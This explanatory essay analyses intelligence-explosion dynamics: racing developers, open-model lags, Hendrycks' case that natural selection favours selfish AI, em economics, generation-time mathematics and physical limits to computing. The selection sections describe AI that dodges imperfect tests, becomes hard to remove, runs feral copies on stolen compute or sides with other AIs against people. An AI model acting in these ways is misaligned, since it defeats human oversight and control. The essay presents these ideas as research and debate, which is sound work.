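|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Nothing | 5 months | 50% |
| 20 points | Nothing | 2.5 months | 75% |
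| 10 points | Half of one's own win | 10 months | None |
| 20 points | Half of one's own win | 5 months | 50% |

Developers test less when a short delay is more likely to make them lose the race, and more when they mind losing less. Hanson suggested that AI companies could own shares in one another, which would make them mind losing less.

A head start reduces the chance of disaster only slightly. If one developer is three months ahead and the other assumptions of the top row hold, the leader tests for six months and the follower for four, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 48%. Under the top row's assumptions, a developer that alone added a five-month pause to its usual testing would have no chance of finishing first.

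The model assumes that developers choose once, without talking to each other, and that no government or customer punishes an unsafe release. Real companies lose money and trust when a product fails, so they have reasons to test even in a close race. Most importantly, the model assumes that finishing first decides everything, which Hanson and Christiano doubt. If being second is still profitable, developers have much less reason to cut testing.

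### How close the developers are

The leading public models are very close in capability. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the model set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it.

Either developer could still have a private lead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see little change in the pace of progress apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included. Unreleased models would also matter most in a private intelligence explosion, because a company can use them for research before outsiders can test or copy them.

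Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how quickly other developers catch up with what the leaders have released. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a public closed model first matched the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at release has varied without an obvious trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

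Other measurements give somewhat longer delays. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on the ECI since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, and notes that the gap resets with every round of releases. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have already seen, so the private tests may be a better guide.

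If capability grows tenfold a year, the leading developer is 1.8 times as capable as a rival 93 days behind and 5.6 times as capable as one nine months behind. If progress has recently doubled in speed, as the evaluation group METR estimates for Anthropic, the same lag in months now means a wider gap in capability than it did before.

These lags support Hanson's claim that advances spread quickly. They count against Bostrom's scenario only if takeoff lasts longer than the lag. A takeoff of three weeks would be over before a developer three months behind could respond. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true delay could be longer. Followers also learn partly from products that leaders choose to sell. If a leader kept its best model for its own research, distillation would no longer help followers keep up.

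### Secrets, chips and pauses

Governments can also affect how close the followers stay. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In an article that month on the chip rules and a crackdown on distillation, the Business Times cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to such data centres entirely. No one yet knows how strictly officials will apply the rule, but these reports suggest that the trade and copying Hanson relies on could become much harder. The rule would reduce the number of rivals, but several large American developers would still compete with one another.

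Anthropic is already trying to keep some of its advances private. It gave METR unusual access to internal data for the November report, but removed much of the most informative evidence from the public version because that evidence could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz notes that the removed material includes the analysis of what might hold progress back. Withholding it fits Hoffman's condition that a leader keep its better methods private. It also suggests that Anthropic thinks its rivals could benefit from the findings, which would not be a worry if its lead were already secure. Outsiders can't tell how long the secrets will last, because researchers change employers and other companies may make the same discoveries.

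In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause AI development even if its competitors did not. The race model predicts that a developer with close rivals would avoid such promises, because it would lose the lead by pausing alone and its rivals would continue. The decision is only weak evidence that competition was the cause, because a company can change its policy for several reasons.

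OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, shows that competition had left some room for caution. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, planned for October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The delay did OpenAI little competitive harm, since GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with the best public model by mid-November. Holding a model back would have been much more damaging in a winner-take-all race. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it had no replacement nearly ready, or if it believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

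In the race model, both developers would be better off if they could agree to test for ten months. Real companies that made such an agreement might break the law. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The risk of further suits gives companies a reason to avoid talking about a slowdown, even though the lawsuit doesn't establish that such talk is illegal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law for talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

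## The view that natural selection keeps acting on AI systems

As long as many developers compete, people will copy some AI systems more than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this is enough for natural selection to shape AI, even if most developers mean well. His critics accept that selection can act on software but doubt that it would act blindly, because people choose which AI systems to keep, much as breeders choose dogs.

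### Three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits responsible. While all three hold, the more successful variants become more common.

Natural selection doesn't require genes, and Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Browsers differed, each version built on the one before, and users downloaded some more than others. Internet Explorer died out despite Microsoft's monopoly, and its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

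The geneticist George Price put the idea into an equation, which doesn't mention biology either:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is any measurable trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term accounts for any change (Δz) between an original and its copies.

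Suppose half of all AI agents ask permission before spending money, and users make 20% more copies of the agents that don't ask. Selection alone cuts the share that ask from 50% to about 45% in one generation. If developers also retrain a tenth of the new copies that don't ask to do so, the share rises to about 51%, because retraining raises it by more than selection still lowers it.

Hendrycks thinks AI systems easily meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The systems will vary because different users, such as an army and an advertising firm, want different agents. Developers copy and adapt existing systems, and even a model trained from scratch inherits designs, data and practice environments from earlier ones. Customers also prefer some systems to others.

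### Generations instead of years

Selection depends on the number of generations, however long each one lasts. Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a population and leaves 1% more copies per generation than the rest. The ratio of its numbers to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. To make up 99% of the population, the variant needs that ratio to grow 9,801-fold, which takes

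ln(9,801) / ln(1.01) ≈ 924 generations

| Extra copies per generation | Generations needed | At 25 years each | At 3 months each | At 1 day each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 23,000 years | 231 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 97 | 2,400 years | 24 years | 3 months |
| 100% | 14 | 350 years | 3.5 years | 2 weeks |

If a generation means a new model every three months, a 1% advantage hardly matters within a human lifetime. But users change the instructions and tools around a model much more often, and Hendrycks expects that AI systems modifying one another will go through many generations in minutes. The calculation also assumes that the advantage lasts for 924 generations, but few products keep an edge through that many versions, because rivals copy whatever works.

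### Wages that only cover the hardware

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes an economy of "ems", software emulations of particular human brains. He had argued in earlier papers that copying would drive ems' wages down to the cost of running them. Shulman (2010) summarises the reasoning in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*.

Suppose an em earns $40 an hour and the computer that runs it costs $2 an hour to rent. Each extra copy makes a profit of $38 an hour, so people make more copies. The extra workers push wages down, and their demand for computers pushes rents up, until both reach, say, $5 an hour. By then the economy might be doubling every few weeks, but most jobs would pay less than a human needs to live on.

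At that point, small differences in productivity determine which ems survive. If a new line of ems is 4% more productive, each can earn $5.20 and pay up to that much to rent a computer. As the new ems multiply, rents rise above $5, and the older ems can no longer afford to run.

Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers traits that people value but that earn no money. An em that spends a tenth of its time on music and jokes must still pay for its computer while it isn't working. If full-time wages only just cover the rent, it goes bankrupt, and ems that only work replace it. Bostrom feared that such competition could eliminate happiness and humour, and even conscious experience if unconscious software could do the same work.

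Wages fall this far only if many sellers compete. Shulman points out that the developer of a better em has a reason to limit copies, as software companies do, because unlimited copying would destroy the profit.

### What selection might favour

Hendrycks expects natural selection to favour selfish AI. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an AI's own information spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. For example, one company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies may copy it. An AI that a firm relies on so heavily in its daily work that removing it would be disruptive is also more likely to still be in use in five years than one that is easy to switch off.

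Cooperation also evolves, but Hendrycks doubts that it would extend to people. Biologists explain much of the altruism among animals with Hamilton's rule, under which a gene for helping relatives spreads if

r · b > c

where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper and r is how closely the two are related. (This r has nothing to do with returns to research.) Two copies of one AI have an r of 1, whereas an AI and a person have an r of about zero. Animals also help others that may return the favour, but a very capable AI might need nothing that people could offer.

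Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that it includes an AI that puts someone out of work by taking over a task, even if the AI has no concept of humans. Selection could easily favour AI that is selfish in this sense without producing AI that wants power.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government in small steps, without any sudden advance in AI. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives both some reason to look after people. If AI can do the work more cheaply, an institution that keeps people in charge may lose out to one that doesn't. This could happen even if no AI is selfish and each one follows its instructions perfectly, because the selection comes from competition between institutions.

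*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind and notes that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That is a big assumption, because a society losing control of its institutions might also have crises that interrupt the research.

### Breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich give the fullest reply to Hendrycks. They agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of selection to show that it will act on AI, then draws conclusions that follow only if selection is blind.

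For Boudry and Friederich, what matters is who controls reproduction. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models. The company's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests is the kind of culling they have in mind. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army might breed it to kill, as some people breed dogs to fight.

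They add that software doesn't evolve in neat family lines, because developers borrow one another's improvements and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Both practices weaken selection between families of AI systems.

Hendrycks anticipated the point about breeding. He argues that developers choose mostly what keeps them competitive, so their choices pass market pressure on to the AI. He imagines commanders who expect to lose a war unless they give AI more control, but who see a 10% chance of losing control of it. They might well accept that risk, although none of them wants that to happen.

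Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who study evolution and AI, take a position in between. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where success depends on an open environment. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses one of their ecosystem examples, Tierra, a computer world where short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites soon evolved there, including programs that had lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead.

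Müller and colleagues think some current AI research is getting closer to an ecosystem. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, so this is still breeding rather than natural selection.

The two sides also disagree about what happens when thousands of people adapt the same freely available model. Müller and colleagues compare this to an ecology, since some users will select for models that grab attention or get past filters. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, where many breeders with different tastes produced a variety of dogs and no single dominant kind. Boudry's answer is good if users' tastes differ, but it works less well for a trait that helps almost any agent spread, such as being hard to remove.

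Müller and colleagues object that farmers never bred animals to be cleverer, whereas developers breed AI for the very ability that could let it escape control. Boudry replies that chess programs far surpass every human player but are no harder to control. But as he and Friederich themselves wrote, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. Chess programs are therefore little evidence about how hard it would be to control an agent that understands these things.

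### What breeders can't see

A breeder can remove only the traits it detects, but even poor tests can hold back a trait with a small advantage. If dishonest agents leave 5% more copies per generation than honest ones, dishonesty still declines as long as tests catch and remove more than about 4.8% of dishonest agents each generation, because 1.05 × 0.952 is just under 1.

If one kind of dishonest agent fails the tests only 1% of the time, it gains about 4% per generation and spreads. Müller and colleagues make the same point about antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. They conclude that any imperfect control will select for AI that can get around it.

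Boudry accepts that this would happen if AI systems "went feral", that is, copied themselves without human control. He thinks they probably will at some point, by accident or through malice, but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, though he names humans as an exception because they helped drive mammoths and other large animals to extinction. He argues that feral AI would face well-behaved AI of similar ability, so the outcome depends largely on whether the defenders keep up.

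### Copies and successors

Selection also needs new variants, which in living things come partly from copying errors. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most about one error per ten billion letters of DNA in plant and animal cells, or up to roughly one error each time a human cell copies its six billion letters. Computers can copy far more accurately. A company can calculate a short check number from a model's file, and a copy with even one wrong bit will almost certainly give a different number. Copying errors could therefore produce almost no new variants of AI models.

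Selection can act on existing variants even when copying is perfect. The calculation of 924 generations, for example, assumed no copying errors. But once one variant had taken over, selection would stop until somebody made a deliberate change.

Developers make such changes all the time, and a self-improving AI would too. No one can copy a model's goals into a different, more capable successor, so developers have to train the goals in again and hope they come out the same. Recursive self-improvement consists of making such successors, so it relies on the step where goals are hardest to preserve.

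An AI that cared about its goals would try to solve this problem, since a successor with other goals would pursue those instead. Boudry and Friederich expect a self-improving AI to plan its own evolution, and see no reason for its choices to be blinder than a human breeder's.

An AI that checks whether each successor shares its goals uses resources it could have spent on growth. Suppose a rival skips the checks and so grows 1% faster. Starting from 1% of the population, the rival takes over in the same 924 generations, even if its own goals change along the way. Shulman expects this kind of pressure to be strong among ems living at subsistence. Competition could force most of them to adopt a software change that raised output, even if it carried some risk of insanity or altered values.

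A patient AI could also grow as fast as its rivals for now and pursue its real goals later. An AI that wanted to give its resources away would then behave like one that wanted to hoard them, so selection would not favor either. This protects an AI's goals only if the competition eventually ends, because otherwise it would have to keep putting them off forever.

### Loyal copies

Shulman's paper describes how a group could suppress selection among its own members. He imagines "superorganisms", groups of related ems (brain emulations) in which each is willing to be deleted for the group's sake. Hamilton's rule makes this willingness more plausible, since among identical copies any sacrifice is worthwhile if it helps the others more than it harms the one making it.

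The group saves an em when it is rested and alert. For each short job, the group runs a fresh copy and deletes it when the job is done. Shulman thinks this could raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group can also test different teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best result. An em that wanted to go on living would refuse such treatment, so superorganisms would probably undercut it in a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware.

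Deletion also keeps the group loyal. The members can test one saved copy exhaustively, including in staged situations, and then use it as the template for millions of workers. They delete each worker before experience has time to change its values. Language models already work a little like this, since a company can start every conversation from the same saved weights.

However, deleting a worker also deletes what it has learned. To keep that knowledge, a group has to save new versions of the worker, and each version's values could have changed. A group under heavy pressure from rivals would have less time to test each version.

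Competition between groups remains, and Shulman thinks it could become more dangerous. He imagines a country that can destroy its enemy by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would be horrified by that loss, but a superorganism could treat it as routine because it could replace its members once it had new hardware.

### Escape through a singleton

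Bostrom's 2004 essay argues that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changes which traits succeed. Such a policy could tax software that gives up valued traits, but a single country that imposed the tax would fall behind the others. The policy therefore requires a singleton, meaning a single decision-maker with no rivals. Selection at the top level stops once a singleton exists, because it has no competitors.

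Shulman describes how superorganisms might form a worldwide arrangement by treaty. Two superorganisms that distrust each other could set up joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. The inspectors would send only short, public messages so they could not pass on secrets, and the two groups would regularly reset them to their saved states. More groups could join until the arrangement covered the world. In his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treats Shulman's paper as an extra argument for Yudkowsky's expectation that one powerful mind will soon rule.

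Selection could still continue inside a singleton. Hendrycks notes that departments in a large company tend to protect themselves and make everyone else depend on them, and an AI that delegates work to other AIs could have the same problem. Shulman acknowledges that a singleton could also be a permanent tyranny. Hendrycks prefers a coalition of AI systems and people that acts together against any member that tries to dominate. This works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined, and it fails if the AI members side with one another against the people.

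Shulman warns that a singleton may be impossible once civilisation has spread through space. Colonists who used almost everything they found to travel faster would reach new places first, and little would be left for anything else.

### Who pays for the copies

Whether natural selection eventually shapes how AI develops depends mainly on how many independent actors there are, how faithfully AI systems pass their goals to successors, and who controls the resources that copies need. The last may be the easiest for people to influence, because a copy of an AI needs a computer to run on, and at present somebody has to pay for that.

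Suppose a runaway agent earned $1.10 for every dollar it spent on renting computers, and spent all its earnings on running more copies. If each round took a week, its numbers would grow about 140-fold in a year. If it earned only 95 cents, it would die out. If Hanson's wage argument is right, the agent would probably struggle to profit from legitimate work, because companies running their own copies would push the price of that work down towards the cost of the hardware. The agent would also have to hide. It could avoid rent by stealing computing time, as computer viruses do, so security may limit its spread more than prices do.

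In a statement from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, Müller and colleagues call for "absolute and complete" central human control over AI reproduction. Developers of open-weight models have already given up control over who copies the models, so any remaining control lies with the people who own the computers.

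## How short a round of improvement can get and how high physics lets it go

Running more copies of an AI takes more computers, and building a better AI also takes time. Generation time is how long one round of improvement takes, from an AI system to the successor it helped to build. Nuclear physicists use the same term for the time between one fission and the fissions it causes. Ord argues that generation time largely determines whether self-improvement could, in theory, reach infinite capability by a particular date.

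An equation that reaches infinity must leave out the things that would slow down a real intelligence explosion. Every round of improvement takes some time, and energy and matter limit how much anyone can compute.

### Continuous growth and growth in rounds

Most models of self-improvement treat progress as continuous, like water filling a bath. A simple example is

dA/dt = A²

where A is capability and t is time in years. If A starts at 1, it reaches 2 after half a year, 10 after 0.9 years and 100 after 0.99 years. After exactly one year it is infinite.

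Now suppose that improvements arrive in rounds, and that the AI's ability stays constant within each round. After the first year, A reaches only 2 with one round a year, 3.7 with four and 6.9 with twelve. Growth still becomes extremely fast, since even with one round a year A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. But A stays finite, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

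The continuous equation avoids this problem because every gain, however small, immediately starts producing further gains. Savers see a mild version of the same effect when a bank pays interest daily instead of yearly.

Growth that happens in steps can sometimes be treated as continuous. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the noise grows in steps because the sound has to travel back to the microphone each time. Ord calculates that each step lasts about a tenth of a second if the two are 30 metres apart, so a continuous equation describes the growth well enough. Such an equation works less well for AI, where a round of improvement can take months.

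Even a continuous equation can eventually outgrow any exponential and still be finite on every date. If A is capability, dA/dt = A · log A does this. Ord suggests that capability could grow this way if each AI researcher's output rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Such cases are rare among continuous equations, but when progress comes in rounds of fixed length, every process that outgrows exponentials stays finite on every date.

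### The condition for reaching infinity

Rounds can also get shorter. Write Tₙ for the length of round n and ΔAₙ for the gain it brings. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity by some finite date if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, and
ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Infinitely many rounds of improvement must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up without limit. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who wrote puzzles about taking infinitely many steps in a finite time.

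If the lengths of the rounds have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a fixed level however many rounds there are. If the lengths have a finite total but the gains do not, capability passes any given level after finitely many rounds, and those rounds all finish before the date by which the whole infinite series ends. Capability therefore passes every level by that date.

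Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a process of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them 24 months. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12 months, the one after that 6, and so on. The total, 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + …, is 48 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. By Ord's theorem, capability would still become infinite at month 48 if each round added the same fixed amount, provided the rounds kept halving in length.

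Any minimum length for a round prevents this. If no round can take less than a month, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the sixth takes one month instead of about three weeks. The sixth ends at 47.5 months, so the seventh is still running at the end of the four years.

| Shortest possible round | Rounds finished within 48 months | Yearly growth in speed after that |
|---|---|---|
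| No minimum | Infinitely many | – |
| 1 week | 8 | 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion-fold |
| 1 month | 6 | 2¹², or about 4,100-fold |
| 6 months | 4 | 4-fold |
| 1 year | 3 | 2-fold |

Once rounds stop getting shorter, growth becomes an ordinary exponential if each round multiplies capability by the same factor, or linear if each round adds the same amount. If the shortest possible round is a year, computers would improve at a pace familiar to the industry, but if it is a month, they would soon reach some physical limit.

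The theorem describes where an endless process would end up, which can be a poor guide to how fast it grows at first. Suppose round n takes 1/n years, so the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. Their total length grows without limit, so capability, A, never becomes infinite. Yet if A starts at 1 and each round multiplies it by 2^A, it has 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years and one month. Now suppose round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. All the rounds fit into about 101 years, so A does become infinite, but the first trillion rounds take about 25 years and add only about 28. For a real company, the minimum length of a round and the size of each gain therefore matter more than whether the theorem's two conditions hold.

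Measurements of recent growth can't show whether those conditions hold either, because the conditions depend on all the rounds still to come. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, capability would be finite on every date. Shrinking doubling times aren't enough either, since they also occur when rounds stay the same length and bring larger gains. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

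### How long a round takes today

AI systems can improve through several feedback loops at once, and some are millions of times faster than others.

| Improvement | Approximate time for one round |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the instructions and tools around a model | Seconds or longer |
| Training a large new model | Often up to 3 months for the main run |
| Building a very large data centre | Up to 2 years |
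| Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |
| Replacing today's most advanced machines for printing chips | Decades |

Developers publish less about post-training, the stage where they teach a trained model to follow instructions and solve problems. Ord recommends that they report its generation time separately. Chip designers work on several generations at once, so the wait between new chips is shorter than the time needed to design one. Nvidia has been releasing new AI chips about once a year.

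The fastest loops probably run out of improvements soonest. An agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions may get better for a while, but the model behind it stays the same. Ord thinks such a loop is very unlikely to take off on its own, because it covers only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research. To keep improving, the agent would eventually need a new model, which would require chips.

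Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a simple spreadsheet model in which retraining delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. An explosion that starts with 100-day training runs takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. With initial runs of 30 days, it takes about twice as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than seven months.

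Better algorithms could shorten training runs. Suppose each new method makes training four times as efficient. A company could then give each model twice as much effective training as the last and still finish in half the time. If the first run took 100 days, the next would take 50, then 25, and so on, and all of them would fit into 200 days. The runs could not keep halving, because training consists of many small adjustments that have to be made one after another, and researchers also need time to test the result.

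Fast progress gives companies another reason to keep runs short. A company that wants the best model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait for better chips and methods. Epoch AI has used this trade-off to estimate the longest training run worth doing. In the simplest version, if the effective compute available for a run grows by a factor of G each year, the best length in years is 1/ln G. That is about five months if G is 10, and 26 days if G is a million. So far, however, runs have been getting longer, by around 30% a year in the decade to about 2024, because companies wanted larger models and were willing to wait for them.

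Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates what a fixed delay does to the feedback. Let R be the strength of the feedback relative to how quickly research gets harder, so that small gains grow from round to round if R is above 1. If a gain takes τ years to come back as better research, it can grow at a rate of at most

ln(R) / τ

a year. If R is 2 and the delay is half a year, an extra gain can at most double every six months. More researchers or chips can bring growth closer to this maximum, but only a shorter delay or stronger feedback raises it.

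AI can improve suddenly even when the delay is long. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, the delay is half a year, yet AI goes from a level representing human ability to one representing superintelligence in 0.45 years, within a single round. Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration, but the scenario shows why requiring, say, six months of testing for every new model would not by itself keep each step small.

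### Four phases

Ord expects generation time to fall at first and then level off, which would divide an intelligence explosion into phases. Before the explosion, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some upper limit.

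For example, suppose each round doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later round is 20% shorter than the one before until rounds reach a minimum of one month. Rounds keep getting shorter for about four and a half years, by which time the AI is about 2,000 times as capable as at the start. After that, capability grows about 4,100-fold a year. If the upper limit is a billion times the starting level, the AI gets close to it about a year and a half later.

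Growth in this example is never infinite, but most of the increase happens in a short time. Ord warns that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up again, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before, and governments would have a tenth of the usual time to respond to each advance.

### Six ceilings

Ord lists six ceilings at which capability could level off. Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it could lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage. Resources also limit capability, because the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars and reaching the others would be slow.

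The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may also lack information that an AI needs, especially about skills that people find hard to put into words. Progress may also stop before reaching any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI that started the process.

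An intelligence explosion that ended with the best possible neural network on the best silicon chip might produce an AI that is far from knowing everything or reasoning perfectly. Two explosions that started from different systems could also end at different levels of intelligence.

On some scales, reaching infinity wouldn't be remarkable. If an AI goes from making a mistake in one task out of ten to making none, the average number of tasks it completes between mistakes rises from about 10 to infinity, while its success rate rises only from 90% to 100%. Ord points out that METR's "time horizon", a widely used measure of how long a task AI can complete, has the same property. An AI could have an infinite time horizon on METR's test tasks and still lack abilities that the test doesn't cover.

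### What physics allows

Some ceilings follow from laws of nature that people have tested thoroughly. Landauer's principle gives the least heat that a computer can release when it erases one bit, a single 0 or 1:

E = k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The best current chips use about a billion times this minimum.

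*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses this principle to derive a limit on a data centre's progress from its power supply. The largest site today, with 1,037 megawatts for its computers, could erase at most about 3.6 × 10²⁹ bits a second at room temperature. Erasures therefore can't grow infinitely, but the limit is so high that the site's chips and software could still improve enormously even if its power were capped.

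Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the principle applies only to operations that lose information. A computer that adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the answer has lost information, because 1 and 4 also make 5. A computer that keeps enough information to run the calculation backwards can in principle recover the energy. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation this way. In practice, every computer makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits.

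CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all computer chips, will reach its own limit much sooner. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that limit by adding up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. Moving data already takes more energy than calculating with it. By the paper's figures, fetching one bit from memory takes about 30 times as much energy as an operation on 16-bit numbers.

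Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² such operations per joule. Their central estimate for the best possible chip is 2.9 × 10¹⁴, or 207 times as many, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. The efficiency of leading AI chips has grown by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 16 years from 2022.

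AI chip designers might reach the limit sooner. They might also exceed it, since the estimate leaves out reversible circuits, signals carried by light and several other possible technologies. But any new technology would need new factories, so it would probably take years to matter.

The limit on efficiency also limits how much computing a dollar can buy. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips eventually became free and reached the estimated efficiency limit, a dollar would buy about 2,000 times as much computing as it did in 2023. Any further gain would need cheaper energy.

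How chips compare with the brain depends on what counts as an operation. On Yudkowsky's estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second, a 20-watt brain performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ per joule, some 360 times as many as an H100 performs at 16-bit precision. But the brain's operations may need only about four bits of precision. In an ideal circuit, a 4-bit operation takes about a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, which would narrow the gap to around 20 times. The best possible silicon chip would then be about nine times as efficient as the brain. If copying a brain in detail takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, however, which is the low end of Sandberg and Bostrom's range, the brain is about ten times as efficient as the best possible silicon chip.

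The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can work together. Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100's clock, so it takes about 6,000 ticks to cross a data centre one kilometre wide. But signals in a computer travel about two million times as fast as signals between neurons, so a computer 300 kilometres across could send a message from one side to the other about as quickly as a brain can. A mind spread across the solar system would wait hours for some of its messages.

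Lloyd worked out the most that any computer could do. In quantum mechanics, a computer with total energy E can perform at most

2E / (πħ)

operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise this total, because each one gets less energy. If one kilogram of matter put all its energy, mc², into computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. In a volume of one litre, it could store about 10³¹ bits.

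Such a computer would be a plasma at around half a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output. Lloyd also considered a computer of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus, which could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

| Limit | Maximum or minimum | Distance from present chips |
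|---|---|---|
| Best silicon chip of the present kind | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule | About 200 times an H100 |
| Erasing a bit at room temperature | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | About a billion times less energy |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ operations a second | At least 20 factors of ten |
| One kilogram with all its energy in use | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second | At least 30 factors of ten |

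The last two rows are rough, because Lloyd counts the simplest logical operations and an AI chip's operations each combine thousands of them.

### Why nearby shortages matter more

A high ceiling has almost no effect until growth gets close to it. In the simplest equation for growth towards a ceiling K,

growth rate = k · (1 − A/K)

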